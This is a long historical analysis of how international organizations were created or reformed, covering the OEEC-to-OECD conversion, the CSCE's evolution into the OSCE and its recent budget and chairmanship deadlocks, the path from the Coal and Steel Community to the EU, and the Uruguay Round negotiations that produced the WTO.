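Douglas Dillon, the American representative, told the ministers that his objection was about procedure. The US Constitution gives Congress power over foreign trade, so the executive branch could make trade agreements only within the authority Congress had voted. Three times in ten years, under presidents of both parties, the executive branch had asked Congress to approve rules that would have helped the GATT function, and Congress had refused each time. It tolerated American participation in the GATT but would not endorse fixed rules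 that might later limit its freedom. Dillon said Congress would also reject a convention containing such rules, so there was no point in signing one.

His statement appears in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development* (1961), the report that recommended ratification. The committee acknowledged that giving up the code was a "major—and painful—concession" for some members. It also noted that the OECD had broader aims than the OEEC but fewer and much less demanding obligations.

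Dillon's argument was convenient for the United States, which disliked the code anyway because it freed trade only among Europeans. But the threat from Congress was real, since the International Trade Organization had already failed for lack of support there.

The Europeans also had less to lose than a few years earlier. The code had removed most of the quotas it targeted, and shortages of foreign currency no longer justified the rest. Every OECD member except Iceland also belonged to the GATT and remained bound by its trade rules. But the countries of Western Europe lost a forum where they had policed one another's quotas more closely than the GATT did.

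### The powers that survived

The OECD's council can still adopt decisions that bind its members. Every member must agree unless it abstains, in which case the decision applies only to the others. No decision binds a member until that member has completed its own constitutional procedures. Under Secretary of State George Ball told the senators that a country opposed to a proposal could either block it by voting against it or exempt itself by abstaining.

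The twenty governments used a similar device for the OEEC's old rules, which lapsed unless the new council approved them. In a separate memorandum, the 18 European members promised to vote for the acts that a preparatory committee had selected. The United States and Canada could release themselves from that promise if they gave notice within ten days of depositing their ratifications, and the act would then apply only to the other members. In December 1961 the OECD adopted binding codes on capital movements and on payments for services, so the OEEC's method of freeing transactions step by step survived outside trade in goods.

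The United States also got its committee of donors. An informal Development Assistance Group had been meeting since early 1960, and the OECD absorbed it as the Development Assistance Committee. Japan took part, although it did not join the OECD until 1964. The committee could compare members' aid and press those that gave little to give more, but it could not set any member's contribution.

Dillon, by then Treasury Secretary, described the events of 1960 to show the senators why consultation justified a treaty. American, German and British central bank interest rates had been close together in the spring. The Federal Reserve then cut its rate from 4 to 3 per cent because business was slowing, while the German rate rose to 5 per cent and the British rate to 6. Short-term money left New York for Frankfurt and London. The US payments deficit rose from an annual rate of $2.9 billion in the first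 half of the year to $4.7 billion in the second, and in October gold briefly sold in London for $40 an ounce, compared with the official price of $35.

The gold scare probably helped the convention through the Senate, but it did not cause the reorganization, because the Group of Four had published its report six months before the scare. No other sudden event explains the change either. The collapse of the free trade talks comes closest, but the four experts were appointed more than a year later.

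The convention took effect on 30 September 1961. The OECD kept the OEEC's legal personality and its base in Paris. It has since grown well beyond Europe and North America and taken on new subjects, partly by absorbing other bodies, such as the Global Partnership on AI in 2024.

### Helsinki: commitments without a treaty

The CSCE started with much less. On 1 August 1975 the leaders of 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act. The states included the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and every European country except Albania. The signatories promised to respect existing borders, settle disputes peacefully, cooperate on trade and science, and respect human rights.

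The states that signed the Helsinki Final Act chose not to make it a treaty, and wrote into the text that it could not be registered as one with the United Nations. The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept the borders left by the Second World War. Western governments were willing to promise not to change borders by force, but they did not want to sign anything that looked like a final legal settlement. The United States, for example, had never recognized the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. By signing a political document, Western governments also avoided a ratification debate at home.

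The Final Act provided only for follow-up meetings. It set up no office, and the host countries supplied the staff. The first meeting, in Belgrade in 1977–78, achieved little beyond fixing the date of the next. The second, in Madrid, lasted almost three years because of quarrels over Afghanistan and Poland. The third, in Vienna, ended in January 1989.

Even so, these meetings led to at least one agreement that went further than many treaties. At Stockholm in 1986, each participant agreed to accept up to three inspections a year of military activities on its territory, with no right to refuse. These inspections depended more on trust and a political bargain than on a founding treaty.

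### Offices and posts, 1990–92

The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. A year later, the leaders of the CSCE states met in Paris and signed the Charter of Paris for a New Europe, which created the first permanent institutions:

- a secretariat in Prague
- a Conflict Prevention Centre in Vienna
- an Office for Free Elections in Warsaw

Foreign ministers would meet at least once a year as a council, and a committee of senior officials would prepare their meetings.

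War in Yugoslavia and the break-up of the Soviet Union then gave the CSCE much more to do. In 1992 its members broadened the Warsaw office into the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), which still observes elections. They also created the posts of High Commissioner on National Minorities and Secretary General. The High Commissioner tries to calm ethnic tensions before they turn violent, and can take up a case without asking all the members first. In September 1992, the CSCE sent its first long-term missions, to three regions of what was left of Yugoslavia.

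In December 1992 the members added a little to their binding law with a convention that created a Court of Conciliation and Arbitration in Geneva. The convention covers only the states that joined it, and in its first decades none of them brought a dispute to the court.

### A new name in Budapest

By 1993 the CSCE had a staff, a budget and missions in the field. At a council meeting in Rome that year, Russia proposed making it an international organization with legal status, but the other members did not agree. The council did adopt a decision asking each state to grant, under its own law, legal capacity to the CSCE's institutions and privileges and immunities to their staff. Only about a quarter of the states have done so, according to the OSCE's *Status under international law*.

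At the Budapest summit in December 1994, the leaders accepted an American proposal to rename the conference an organization from 1 January 1995. They stated in the same decision that the new name changed "neither the character of our CSCE commitments nor the status of the CSCE". Several of its bodies also got new names, such as the committee that met regularly in Vienna, which became the Permanent Council.

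Little changed on the date usually given for the OSCE's creation. The members had already made the more important changes between 1990 and 1993, when they created most of its offices.

### The failed convention of 2007

Lawyers disagree about whether the OSCE is an international organization. The UN's International Law Commission defines one as a body that is established by a treaty or another instrument governed by international law and has its own legal personality (cited in Simonet and Lüber's article on the OSCE's status). The OSCE does not easily fit this definition because the Final Act and the Charter of Paris are political documents. Some lawyers reply that an organization can come into being gradually, as regular meetings acquire permanent bodies.

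Governments have tried to settle the matter several times. A group of experts started drafting a convention on legal personality in the late 1990s but stopped after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to a 2009 US diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks, the United States had long opposed such a convention but changed its mind in late 2006, provided that the text dealt only with legal personality, privileges and immunities. Negotiators practically finished the draft in 2007, according to the same cable, but Russia insisted that a charter for the organization enter into force at the same time.

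The disagreement appears in three footnotes to the draft convention, added at the request of two states, that make the convention conditional on a founding document. The OSCE's *Report to the Ministerial Council on Strengthening the Legal Framework* (2012) records that every state still supported the convention itself, but they could not agree to adopt it.

The states that wanted a charter pointed out that the United Nations, the Council of Europe and NATO all have founding treaties, and said they could not ratify a convention for a body without one. Others thought the draft already dealt with this. The first group had a reasonable legal point, since it is odd to define the privileges of an organization that no legal text has founded. But states can recognize a body's legal personality without rewriting its rules, and doing so would have solved most of the practical problems.

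The political disagreement was about what a charter would say. At the Madrid ministerial meeting in November 2007, Russia and six allied states submitted a first draft and wanted to adopt a charter within a year. The Jamestown Foundation's *Organizational Setbacks at OSCE's Year-End Ministerial Conference* attributes this to a Russian wish for a security organization that could compete with NATO. Jamestown, a Washington think tank, is usually critical of Moscow, but its explanation fits Russia's requests since the early 1990s for a stronger pan-European body. The same seven states proposed limits on ODIHR's election observers in 2007. Western governments therefore had reason to fear that they would lose parts of the OSCE they valued if they negotiated a charter.

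A working group kept meeting two or three times a year until 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It left four options: adopt the 2007 draft, adopt it together with a founding document, combine the two, or let willing states ratify the draft among themselves. The fourth would avoid the veto, much as the protocol of 1946 did when governments closed the health office in Paris, but it would do little for staff working in a country that chose not to join.

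### What the missing treaty costs

By the OSCE's own account, it has difficulty signing contracts and buying equipment. Its officials often have to use memorandums of understanding instead of legally enforceable agreements. Its staff have no common set of immunities, so they depend on national laws and whatever the OSCE can negotiate with each host government. According to the 2009 cable, a convention would save money and make work much easier for missions in hostile countries.

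Russia still holds three members of the OSCE's former monitoring mission in Ukraine, whose release the Ukrainian foreign minister demanded again in December 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua. A treaty would have given the OSCE a clearer legal claim to their release, but it is doubtful that a government fighting a full-scale war would have honoured it.

The lack of legal personality causes the OSCE difficulties, but it still employs about 2,000 people and has run field missions for more than thirty years. Its worst recent problems come from its voting rule, and legal personality would not have prevented them.

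### Five years without a budget

Nearly every OSCE decision, including the annual budget, needs the consensus of all 57 participating states. From 2021 until March 2026, the states could not agree on a budget. Kantaria (2026) explains in *Consensus or Collapse?* that the organization ran on monthly allotments based on its 2021 budget of €138.2 million, which made long-term planning difficult.

Russia blocked the budget mainly because it objected to the work of ODIHR. Armenia and Azerbaijan blocked it over OSCE activities connected with their conflict in Nagorno-Karabakh. *Ministerial Council lays bare the OSCE’s mounting challenges and struggle for relevance* (Liechtenstein, 2025) reports that the United States joined the dispute in December 2025 and demanded a cut of at least €15 million within a year. The American representative also set conditions for his country's continued participation.

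The OSCE states finally adopted a budget of €123.1 million on 19 March 2026, €15.1 million below the 2021 figure and almost exactly the cut the United States had asked for. More than 100 staff had to leave, according to Liechtenstein (2026), in *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock*. On 27 November the states agreed on the 2027 budget, before the year began. Russia's envoy said that it was €123.2 million and that Russia had joined the consensus because the drafters had listened to its objections. Spending on the human rights institutions that Russia criticizes will stay at its 2026 level, according to Mamrov (2026), in *Полянский заявил, что постоянный совет ОБСЕ принял бюджет в 123,2 млн евро*, a report for the Russian state news site Vesti.

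The veto therefore gave both governments influence over OSCE spending, so the two budgets are weaker evidence of recovery than they first appear.

### No chair for 2027

A different member state chairs the OSCE each year, and choosing it also requires consensus. Cyprus applied in December 2024 to chair it in 2027, but Türkiye would not agree, diplomats told SHR Monitor, a news site on security and human rights. By December 2026 Armenia, Azerbaijan, Austria and Norway had all offered to do so, but none had everyone's support (Ticinonews' *Il nodo sulla presidenza mette a rischio il futuro dell'organizzazione* (2026)).

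Switzerland, which chaired the OSCE in 2026, proposed naming the next three chairs in advance to make the organization more stable and its leadership more predictable, according to Noovo Info's *L’OSCE clôt sa conférence annuelle sans accord sur sa future présidence* (2026). The Swiss government said in November that a large majority of states supported this, but the ministerial meeting in Lugano on 3 and 4 December ended without a decision. The American and Russian foreign ministers stayed away, and only 20 of the 57 states sent a minister, according to Observador's *OSCE está em crise e futuro depende de Rússia e EUA* (2026). About 40 had sent one the year before.

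Without an agreement by 31 December, the OSCE will have no chair for the first time. The Swiss state secretary, Alexandre Fasel, warned that this would mean "no more Permanent Council, no more decisions and no more dialogue" (quoted in Ziegler 2026, *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country*). Fasel had reason to put it starkly because he was trying to push the delegates towards a deal, but the chair does convene the council and lead most of the OSCE's daily diplomacy.

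The OSCE could try to end deadlocks by suspending the states that block decisions. Its members gave themselves a narrow power to do this in January 1992, when they agreed that they could act without the consent of a state guilty of clear and gross violations of its commitments. They used it against Yugoslavia that July. Yugoslavia then refused to extend the CSCE's missions on its territory, and the missions had to leave in 1993. Kantaria advises against suspension because the OSCE would lose its value as a place where opponents talk, and recommends more flexible procedures and more voluntary funding instead. Voluntary funding can keep projects running, but it doesn't resolve a deadlock over who should chair the organization.

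### Two kinds of conversion

The end of the Cold War was a much bigger shock than anything that preceded the OECD, yet the OSCE ended up with the weaker legal basis. The shock convinced governments that they needed permanent offices, which they could create by political decision within months. A treaty would have required them to agree on the organization's purpose, and Russia and the West soon disagreed about that. The OEEC's members already had a treaty in 1960, and they badly wanted to bring in the United States, which would join only under a new one.

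The United States limited the legal commitments in both cases. In 1960 it would join the OECD only if the trade code was removed, and the other governments could satisfy it by weakening the treaty. It opposed even a narrow convention for the OSCE until 2006. Russia's demand for a stronger document then became the obstacle, and weakening the text could not meet that demand.

Although the OECD is based on a treaty, any member can block a decision, just as any OSCE state can. But an OECD member with doubts can abstain and let the others go ahead, and OECD members are on far better terms with one another than OSCE states are. The OSCE was designed to include governments that distrust one another, so it has a greater need than the OECD for a way around a single objection.

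| Test | OEEC, 1948–61 | OECD, from 1961 | CSCE, 1975–90 | OSCE, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty and legal personality | New treaty, same legal personality | Political agreement only | Still no founding treaty or agreed legal personality |
| Standing machinery | Secretariat and budget | Same, with a new committee of aid donors | Follow-up meetings run by the host | Secretariat, field missions and an agreed budget, but no chair for 2027 |
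| Authority | Unanimous binding decisions, including a trade code | Unanimous binding decisions with abstentions, no trade code | Consensus, with military inspections from 1986 | Consensus for most decisions, some independent monitoring |
| Common coverage | 18 European members by 1961 | 20 members at first, some rules for Europeans only | 35 states, one set of commitments | 57 states, one set of political commitments |

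## From the Coal and Steel Community to the European Union

The European Union (EU) grew out of the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC), which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded in 1951. Most of the regimes described so far covered a whole field or a large part of the world, and their central bodies had little power at first. The ECSC covered only two industries in these six countries, but its executive could give orders to companies and fine them. Over the next six decades the members extended joint rules to most of the economy, mainly by giving existing bodies more powers. They also merged three executives and brought a separate agreement on border checks into the EU.

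### The High Authority

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority, so that the two countries could not easily go to war again. The treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) took effect in July 1952, and the Community's executive, the High Authority, began work that August. Governments chose eight of its nine members by agreement, and those eight elected the ninth. The members decided by majority vote and could not take instructions from any government.

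The text in CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) gave the High Authority wide powers. It could:

- tax coal and steel production, at up to 1 per cent of its value unless two thirds of the Council of ministers agreed to more
- borrow money and lend it to companies
- approve or forbid mergers
- set maximum prices after consulting the Council
- set production quotas in a severe slump, if the Council agreed

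If several steelmakers secretly agreed to limit their output, their agreement was void and none of them could enforce it in court. The High Authority could send officials to check their records, with the same powers as each country's own tax inspectors. After hearing a company's side, the Authority could fine it up to a tenth of its annual turnover. National authorities had to collect the fine once they had confirmed that the Authority's decision was genuine. The company could appeal to the Community's Court of Justice, and only that court could suspend collection.

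The High Authority had less power over governments. If a state broke the treaty and did not win an appeal, the High Authority could withhold money it owed that state or let the other members retaliate, but only if two thirds of the Council agreed. Governments also kept most of their control over trade with the rest of the world. When coal sales slumped in the late 1950s, the High Authority asked for production quotas and the Council refused.

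### The army France voted down

In October 1950, a few months after the Korean War began, the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army that would include West German soldiers. The same six states signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to postpone debate on it indefinitely, which ended the plan.

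The historian Mourlon-Druol gives three reasons why France refused to ratify the European Defence Community (EDC) treaty. Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended, so German rearmament seemed less urgent. The elections of 1951 had strengthened the Gaullists and Communists, who opposed the plan. The original proposal had also been easier for the French to accept because it contained clauses that discriminated against West Germany, which had since negotiated them away. Deschamps (1997) adds in *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty* that strong American pressure irritated French deputies. West Germany rearmed anyway, as a member of NATO.

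The Korean War prompted a proposal for a much more powerful central body within months, but the fear behind it had faded by the time the French parliament voted almost four years later. The coal and steel treaty had taken about 15 months from signature to entry into force. It also required governments to give up much less, since they could share control of their steel mills and still command their own armies.

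### Messina and Rome

The foreign ministers of the six met at Messina, in Sicily, in June 1955. They agreed to take the next step towards a united Europe "in the economic field", according to CVCE's *Resolution adopted by the Foreign Ministers of the ECSC Member States* (1955). They wanted to create a common market without customs duties or quotas and to develop nuclear energy together. They invited Britain to join the preparatory work, but Britain soon withdrew.

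In March 1957 the six signed two treaties in Rome. One created the EEC and the other Euratom, the nuclear energy community whose inspectors later competed with the IAEA's. The EEC covered most of the economy rather than just coal and steel, but governments kept more of the decisions for themselves. Its executive, the Commission, was weaker than the High Authority. The Commission proposed laws, and the Council of ministers normally decided whether to adopt them.

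There were now three Communities with the same six members. A convention signed on the same day gave them a single court and a single parliamentary assembly, which grew from 78 members to 142. According to CVCE's *Treaty establishing the EEC* (1957), the governments shared these bodies to limit the number of institutions doing similar work.

The shared court soon strengthened the system. In 1963 it ruled, in a case about a Dutch customs charge, that companies and individuals could rely on the EEC treaty in national courts. A year later it ruled that Community law took priority over national law. National judges gradually accepted both principles, although some reserved the right to protect their own constitutions. A government that ignored a Community rule could therefore lose a case in its own courts.

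### Merging three executives

The six signed the Merger Treaty on 8 April 1965, and it took effect on 1 July 1967. One Commission replaced the High Authority and the commissions of the EEC and Euratom, and one Council replaced three. The new Commission had 14 members for a transitional period and was then supposed to shrink to nine, while the three bodies it replaced had 23 together.

The merger changed the administration much more than the law. The *Treaty establishing a Single Council and a Single Commission* (1965, text from CVCE) gave the new Commission only the powers set out in each of the older treaties. The same commissioners could therefore fine a steel company under one treaty but needed the Council's approval for most farm rules under another. The merger created a single civil service and combined most of the budgets, but the tax on coal and steel continued.

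The merging bodies already shared much of their machinery, which helped them as it had helped the telegraph and radio unions and the two drug boards. This merger was easier than those in one respect, because all three Communities had exactly the same members. But the High Authority still had historical powers to lose, and Edmund Wellenstein, its last secretary-general, later spoke of the need to defend them during the merger, according to CVCE's *Merging the executives*.

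### The French boycott

From 1 January 1966, the EEC's Council was due to take many more decisions by weighted majority. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. France's five partners had 13 votes between them, so they could outvote it.

President Charles de Gaulle objected to this and to a Commission plan to give itself and the assembly more control over the budget. On 1 July 1965, less than three months after signing the Merger Treaty, France recalled its representative and stopped attending the Council. It stayed away for about six months and, according to Danescu's *The Luxembourg Compromise* (2013), returned partly because it feared that long isolation would damage its economy.

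The settlement of January 1966 left the dispute unresolved. The ministers promised to look for solutions acceptable to everyone when a country's "very important interests" were at stake. France held that they must keep talking until all agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the six recorded their disagreement. A British minister later told Parliament that the compromise was "not a treaty or a formal international agreement" (Hansard, 1974).

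In practice, governments used the compromise to make unanimity normal, sometimes even on minor matters. Danescu considers this a loophole that became harder to manage as more countries joined. *Spanning the River*, an article on the crisis, treats the compromise as the origin of Europe's political order, rather than the start of a blockade, as is usual. Danescu's account fits the next twenty years better, since a single government could often hold up a decision that the treaty left to a majority. But the compromise brought France back, and the voting rules stayed in the treaty, so the members could return to them later.

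### One legal personality

The Single European Act, which took effect on 1 July 1987, set out to complete a single market by the end of 1992. It allowed ministers to adopt most of the necessary laws by majority vote.

The Maastricht Treaty created the European Union in 1993 and set a timetable for a common currency, which Britain and Denmark did not have to adopt. Governments also agreed to cooperate on foreign policy, policing and immigration, but kept these subjects largely outside the control of the Commission and the Court.

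The three original Communities remained separate in law. The ECSC treaty expired in 2002 at the end of its 50-year term, and the European Community, the renamed EEC, took over its work. In 2005 French and Dutch voters rejected a constitution for the Union. The Lisbon Treaty, which kept many of the constitution's reforms, took effect in December 2009. It replaced the European Community with the Union and gave the Union a single legal personality. Euratom is still a separate legal entity, although it shares the Union's institutions. By 2009 the members had therefore come close to the single Community under one treaty envisaged in the 1965 Merger Treaty.

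Some political scientists explain this growth as "spillover", in which joint control of one sector creates pressure for joint control of other sectors. Others explain it as a series of bargains between governments.

### How the EU absorbed Schengen

In the Luxembourg village of Schengen on 14 June 1985, five of the ten EEC members (France, West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) signed an agreement on border checks. They acted outside the Community because the ten could not agree to abolish the checks.

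The agreement applied provisionally from the next day. EUR-Lex's *The Schengen acquis* (2000) shows how modest the first measures were. Drivers could put a green disc at least eight centimetres wide on the windscreen to show that they had nothing to declare, and border guards would normally let them drive through slowly without stopping. The five governments hoped to end checks on people by 1990 and move them to the group's outer borders. A convention signed in 1990 set out the rules on visas, police cooperation and shared data, and created an Executive Committee to run the system. The first countries lifted their checks in March 1995.

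By the end of 1996, all of the EU's fifteen members except Britain and Ireland had signed the Schengen agreement. Britain wanted to keep its border controls, and Ireland wanted to keep free movement with Britain. The Dutch government, which chaired the EU in the first half of 1997, had hoped to bring all fifteen into Schengen. FECL's *IGC 'Non-Paper' on Schengen and the EU*, an article in a newsletter on European policing and migration, reports that the Dutch gave up this idea after Tony Blair, then leader of the opposition, made clear that a Labour government would keep the controls too. The negotiators then looked for a way to bring Schengen into the EU without Britain and Ireland.

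They had a convenient opportunity because the members were already revising the EU's treaties. The result was a protocol to the Amsterdam Treaty, which took effect on 1 May 1999. Garante Privacy's *Protocol integrating the Schengen acquis into the framework of the European Union* gives the terms:

1. The existing Schengen rules became EU law for the thirteen signatories. They filled some 1,500 pages, according to The Irish Times' *An Area Of Freedom, Security, And Justice*.
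2. The EU's Council replaced the Schengen Executive Committee.
3. The Schengen secretariat joined the Council's own staff. It had 71 employees, according to Statewatch's *EU-Schengen*.
4. The Council had to decide unanimously which part of the EU treaties each rule belonged to. Until it did, the rule counted as police and judicial cooperation, where governments kept more control.
5. The Court of Justice gained jurisdiction over the rules, but not over measures to maintain law and order or internal security.
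6. Every country that later applied to join the EU had to accept the Schengen rules in full.

Britain and Ireland obtained opt-outs. They could ask to take part in some or all of the rules, but any one of the thirteen could refuse. A minister told Parliament that the British government learned about this veto from a revised treaty text on 19 June 1997, after the Amsterdam summit had ended (Hansard (1998)). Denmark had signed the Schengen agreements but did not want the EU to control its immigration policy. It remained bound to the other signatories by its existing obligations on borders and visas, not by the new Community law. Norway and Iceland, which do not belong to the EU, took part through a separate agreement.

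The exceptions made decisions complicated. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, complained in *EU Schengen acquis incorporation "mess"* that meetings of interior and justice ministers would have at least ten levels of decision-making. But the exceptions meant that Britain did not have to agree to lift its own border checks. Without them, Schengen would probably have stayed outside the EU for longer.

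### Limits as a precedent

The EU shows that a narrow body with real power can grow into a broad one. That makes it an attractive model for a global regulator, but several of the conditions that allowed it to grow would be hard to reproduce.

The six founders were neighbouring democracies with market economies, and only European states could join them. Yet Germany had occupied four of the other five during the war, and parts of Italy too. West Germany had an unusual reason to accept the High Authority. The Allies still controlled its heavy industry in 1950, so it gained equal status by sharing powers it did not fully have, a benefit that a government already in control of its own industry would not get.

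The United States also helped from outside. In August 1952 it became the first non-member to recognize the ECSC, according to Lumen Learning's *European Unification*, and said it would deal with the Community directly on coal and steel. It also protected Western Europe through NATO, which let the six concentrate on economic integration after the army plan failed. A global regime would have no friendly superpower outside it, because the largest powers would have to accept its rules themselves. The defence vote also showed that American pressure did not always work, even on an ally.

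The court may be the hardest part to copy. Its rulings have force largely because national judges apply them and governments usually obey their own courts. A treaty could give a world body a court, but judges in China, Russia or the United States might not enforce its decisions against their own governments.

A more practical lesson from Schengen is that a small group can test strict rules before a larger organization adopts them. But the thirteen signatories already belonged to the EU, which had a council, a court and a procedure for revising its treaties. Where no such organization exists, a small group can succeed and still have no larger body to adopt its rules.

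### The four tests

| Test | ECSC, 1952 | Communities, 1967 | EU, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | One treaty for 50 years, legal personality | Three treaties and three legal personalities | Union with one legal personality, Euratom still separate |
| Standing machinery | High Authority, council, court and assembly, funded by a levy | One commission, council, court and assembly for all three | Same main institutions, plus a central bank and many agencies |
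| Authority | Binding orders and fines for companies, some decisions need the Council | Same powers over coal and steel, frequent unanimity elsewhere | Majority votes on most laws, unanimity on tax and most foreign policy, binding court rulings |
| Common coverage | Six states, two industries | Six states, most of the economy | 27 states, with exceptions such as Ireland's opt-out from Schengen |

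## From the GATT to the World Trade Organization

The WTO replaced the GATT in January 1995. Governments had tried to create a trade organization twice, in the late 1940s and in 1955, but the US Congress did not approve either one. The third attempt succeeded as part of a much larger bargain, the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations. To make other countries accept the whole bargain, the United States and the European Community (EC) planned to leave the old agreement. Any country that refused the new one would then lose its guaranteed access to both markets.

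### The organization that never opened

In March 1948, fifty-three countries signed a charter in Havana for the International Trade Organization (ITO). The charter covered employment, investment, cartels and commodity agreements as well as tariffs.

Schmidt (2015), the chief US negotiator in the last year of the Uruguay Round, writes in his memoir *How We Created the WTO* that opponents attacked the ITO charter as a threat to American sovereignty. The Truman administration gave up on the charter before Congress had voted, although Schmidt writes that Congress rejected it.

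While the GATT remained provisional, governments applied most of its rules only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". They could therefore keep older laws that broke the rules, and they did not need to ratify the agreement formally. *The Road from GATT to MTO* (Patterson and Patterson, 1994) describes how the United States used this exemption to keep taxing subsidized imports without having to show that they harmed American producers, and to keep allowing only American ships to carry cargo between its own ports. The provisional arrangement also let any government leave on 60 days' notice.

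The Havana conference had set up an interim commission to prepare for the ITO, much as the founders of the World Health Organization had done two years earlier. When the ITO failed, the commission's small staff continued under a British official, Eric Wyndham White, and served the GATT instead. Formally, they still worked for the commission.

The members filled other gaps as they went along. The GATT's text provided for majority votes, but from 1959 members usually decided by consensus. In 1961 they approved quotas on cotton textiles that plainly broke the GATT's rules, and the secretariat helped run them. Patterson and Patterson, one of whom had been the GATT's deputy director-general, think this pragmatism worked very well while the membership was small and like-minded.

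In 1955 the GATT's members drew up plans for a modest Organization for Trade Cooperation to administer the agreement. Patterson and Patterson say that the United States opposed it and that other countries did not feel strongly about it. The American opposition was in Congress, which ignored President Eisenhower's request to approve the plan.

### Four strains

GATT membership more than doubled in the 1960s, mostly because small developing countries joined. Tariffs had also fallen so far that negotiators turned to other barriers, such as subsidies and technical standards. Amending the GATT to deal with these looked almost impossible, so the Tokyo Round of 1973–79 produced nine separate agreements, often called codes. By March 1994, only 29 developing and formerly communist countries had signed any of them.

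The codes fitted badly with the GATT's most-favoured-nation rule, which required a member to give every other member the best treatment it gave to any country. A government that had not signed a code could therefore claim its benefits without accepting its duties. Several codes also had their own dispute settlement procedures, which sometimes conflicted with the GATT's.

Steinberg (2009), in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*, explains that under the GATT's dispute procedure, the government accused of breaking the rules could block a case at three points. It could stop the members from appointing a panel to hear the complaint. If a panel ruled against it, it could stop the members from adopting the panel's report, and the ruling had no legal force until they did. If it ignored an adopted report, it could stop them from authorizing retaliation.

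The United States responded by acting alone. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 lets the government impose sanctions on countries whose trade practices it considers unfair. When a foreign government blocked a GATT case, the United States often threatened sanctions unless that government changed its policy. Other countries disliked being judged by the American trade office, but they had helped create the problem by blocking cases.

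The fourth strain was that the GATT covered only trade in goods. It had no general rules for banks, engineers or telephone companies that sold services abroad, and it did not require members to protect foreign patents. Rich countries increasingly wanted rules on both, while many developing countries feared that stronger patents would make medicines and seeds more expensive.

### From a study to a draft charter

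Ministers launched the Uruguay Round at Punta del Este, Uruguay, in September 1986. They put services and intellectual property on the agenda alongside farming and textiles. They also set up a group to improve the way the GATT worked, but did not mention a new organization.

The idea for a World Trade Organization came mainly from outside the talks. John Jackson, an American law professor, proposed it in a study for the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London. He wanted a short charter with few trade rules of its own that would give the GATT and its codes a secure legal basis and a common administration.

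In 1990 the EC drew on Jackson's study to propose a Multilateral Trade Organization. It wanted one dispute procedure for every agreement, a proper legal basis for the secretariat, and closer cooperation with the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Canada made a similar proposal and hoped a stronger institution would discourage regional trade blocs and unilateral sanctions. The United States suggested only a management board, which could later draw up plans for a successor to the GATT.

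Ministers were supposed to finish the round in Brussels that December, but the meeting broke down. The draft before them included an annex called "Basic Elements of an Organizational Agreement", which was a blank page.

A year later Arthur Dunkel, the GATT's director-general, put forward a 436-page draft of the whole package. Governments had already agreed on most of it, and his staff wrote compromises for the rest. The draft included a charter for the Multilateral Trade Organization. Patterson and Patterson report that many of the national officials who worked on the charter were fairly junior and less alert to its political implications than their superiors.

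The United States was the only country to demand that the charter be dropped. It shared the organization's aims but did not want other members to change its obligations by outvoting it. In 1993 it proposed an alternative with a similar structure but no independent legal standing, and no other delegation supported the proposal. The EC and Canada saw many of the same faults in the draft charter but preferred to correct them.

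| Issue | Draft of 1991 | American demand | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | Majority vote | Weighted votes, later consensus | Consensus, with a majority vote if it fails |
| Interpreting the rules | Majority vote | Consensus | Three quarters of the members |
| Amendments | Bind everyone once two thirds accept them | Bind only those that accept | Bind only those that accept, if they alter rights or obligations |
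| Refusing to apply the rules to a particular member | Possibly one agreement at a time | All the agreements or none | All the agreements or none |

### The deadline of 15 December 1993

Congress set the final timetable. Under a procedure called fast track, it agreed to vote for or against a trade agreement without amending it. In June 1993 it extended this authority for the Uruguay Round, which gave the negotiators until 15 December to finish. Other governments knew that if they missed the date, Congress could amend the agreement. Schmidt thinks the timing just before Christmas also helped, because everyone wanted to go home.

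The United States kept its reservation about the charter until the last morning of the negotiations. Schmidt had told the other negotiators that Congress would accept the organization only if the rest of the package was good enough to outweigh fears about sovereignty. This reluctance therefore gave the United States leverage on other subjects too.

Early on 15 December he went to Peter Sutherland, Dunkel's successor, with an offer. The United States would give up its reservation if all the others gave up theirs and the Multilateral Trade Organization was renamed the World Trade Organization. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan had told him that the word "multilateral" was jargon. The EC asked for a short break and then agreed. The change came too late for the printers, so officials wrote the new name into the documents by hand.

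The United States got more in return for its support than the story suggests. Negotiators had already rewritten the voting rules, largely to suit the United States, and American companies had won international protection for patents and copyright. Ministers signed the agreement in Marrakesh in April 1994, and Congress approved it that December.

### How the single undertaking worked

The Uruguay Round ended as a single undertaking, meaning that countries had to accept all of the agreements or none. The only exceptions were four of the Tokyo Round agreements, on aircraft, government purchasing, dairy products and beef, which remained optional.

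Patterson and Patterson trace this rule to the 1986 declaration, but its text is less clear. It called the launch, conduct and implementation of the talks "parts of a single undertaking", but it also allowed early agreements to take effect before the round ended. This wording supports Patel (2003), who argues in *Single Undertaking*, a paper for the South Centre, an organization of developing countries, that negotiators later changed the phrase's meaning. At first it described how to run the talks, and by the end it obliged every member to accept every result.

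Announcing such a rule would not have been enough to enforce it. A country could have refused the new agreements and stayed in the old GATT, where the most-favoured-nation rule still protected its exports. Steinberg reports that in 1991 American and EC negotiators agreed on a way around this, which they called "the power play":

1. The negotiators would write a new version of the GATT, known as GATT 1994, with the same substance as the old one but a separate legal existence.
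2. Countries could join it only by accepting all the main agreements, including those on services and intellectual property.
3. The United States and the EC would join the new agreement and withdraw from the GATT of 1947.
4. Their duty to give equal treatment to the old GATT's members would end, and they would owe it only to countries that had accepted the package.

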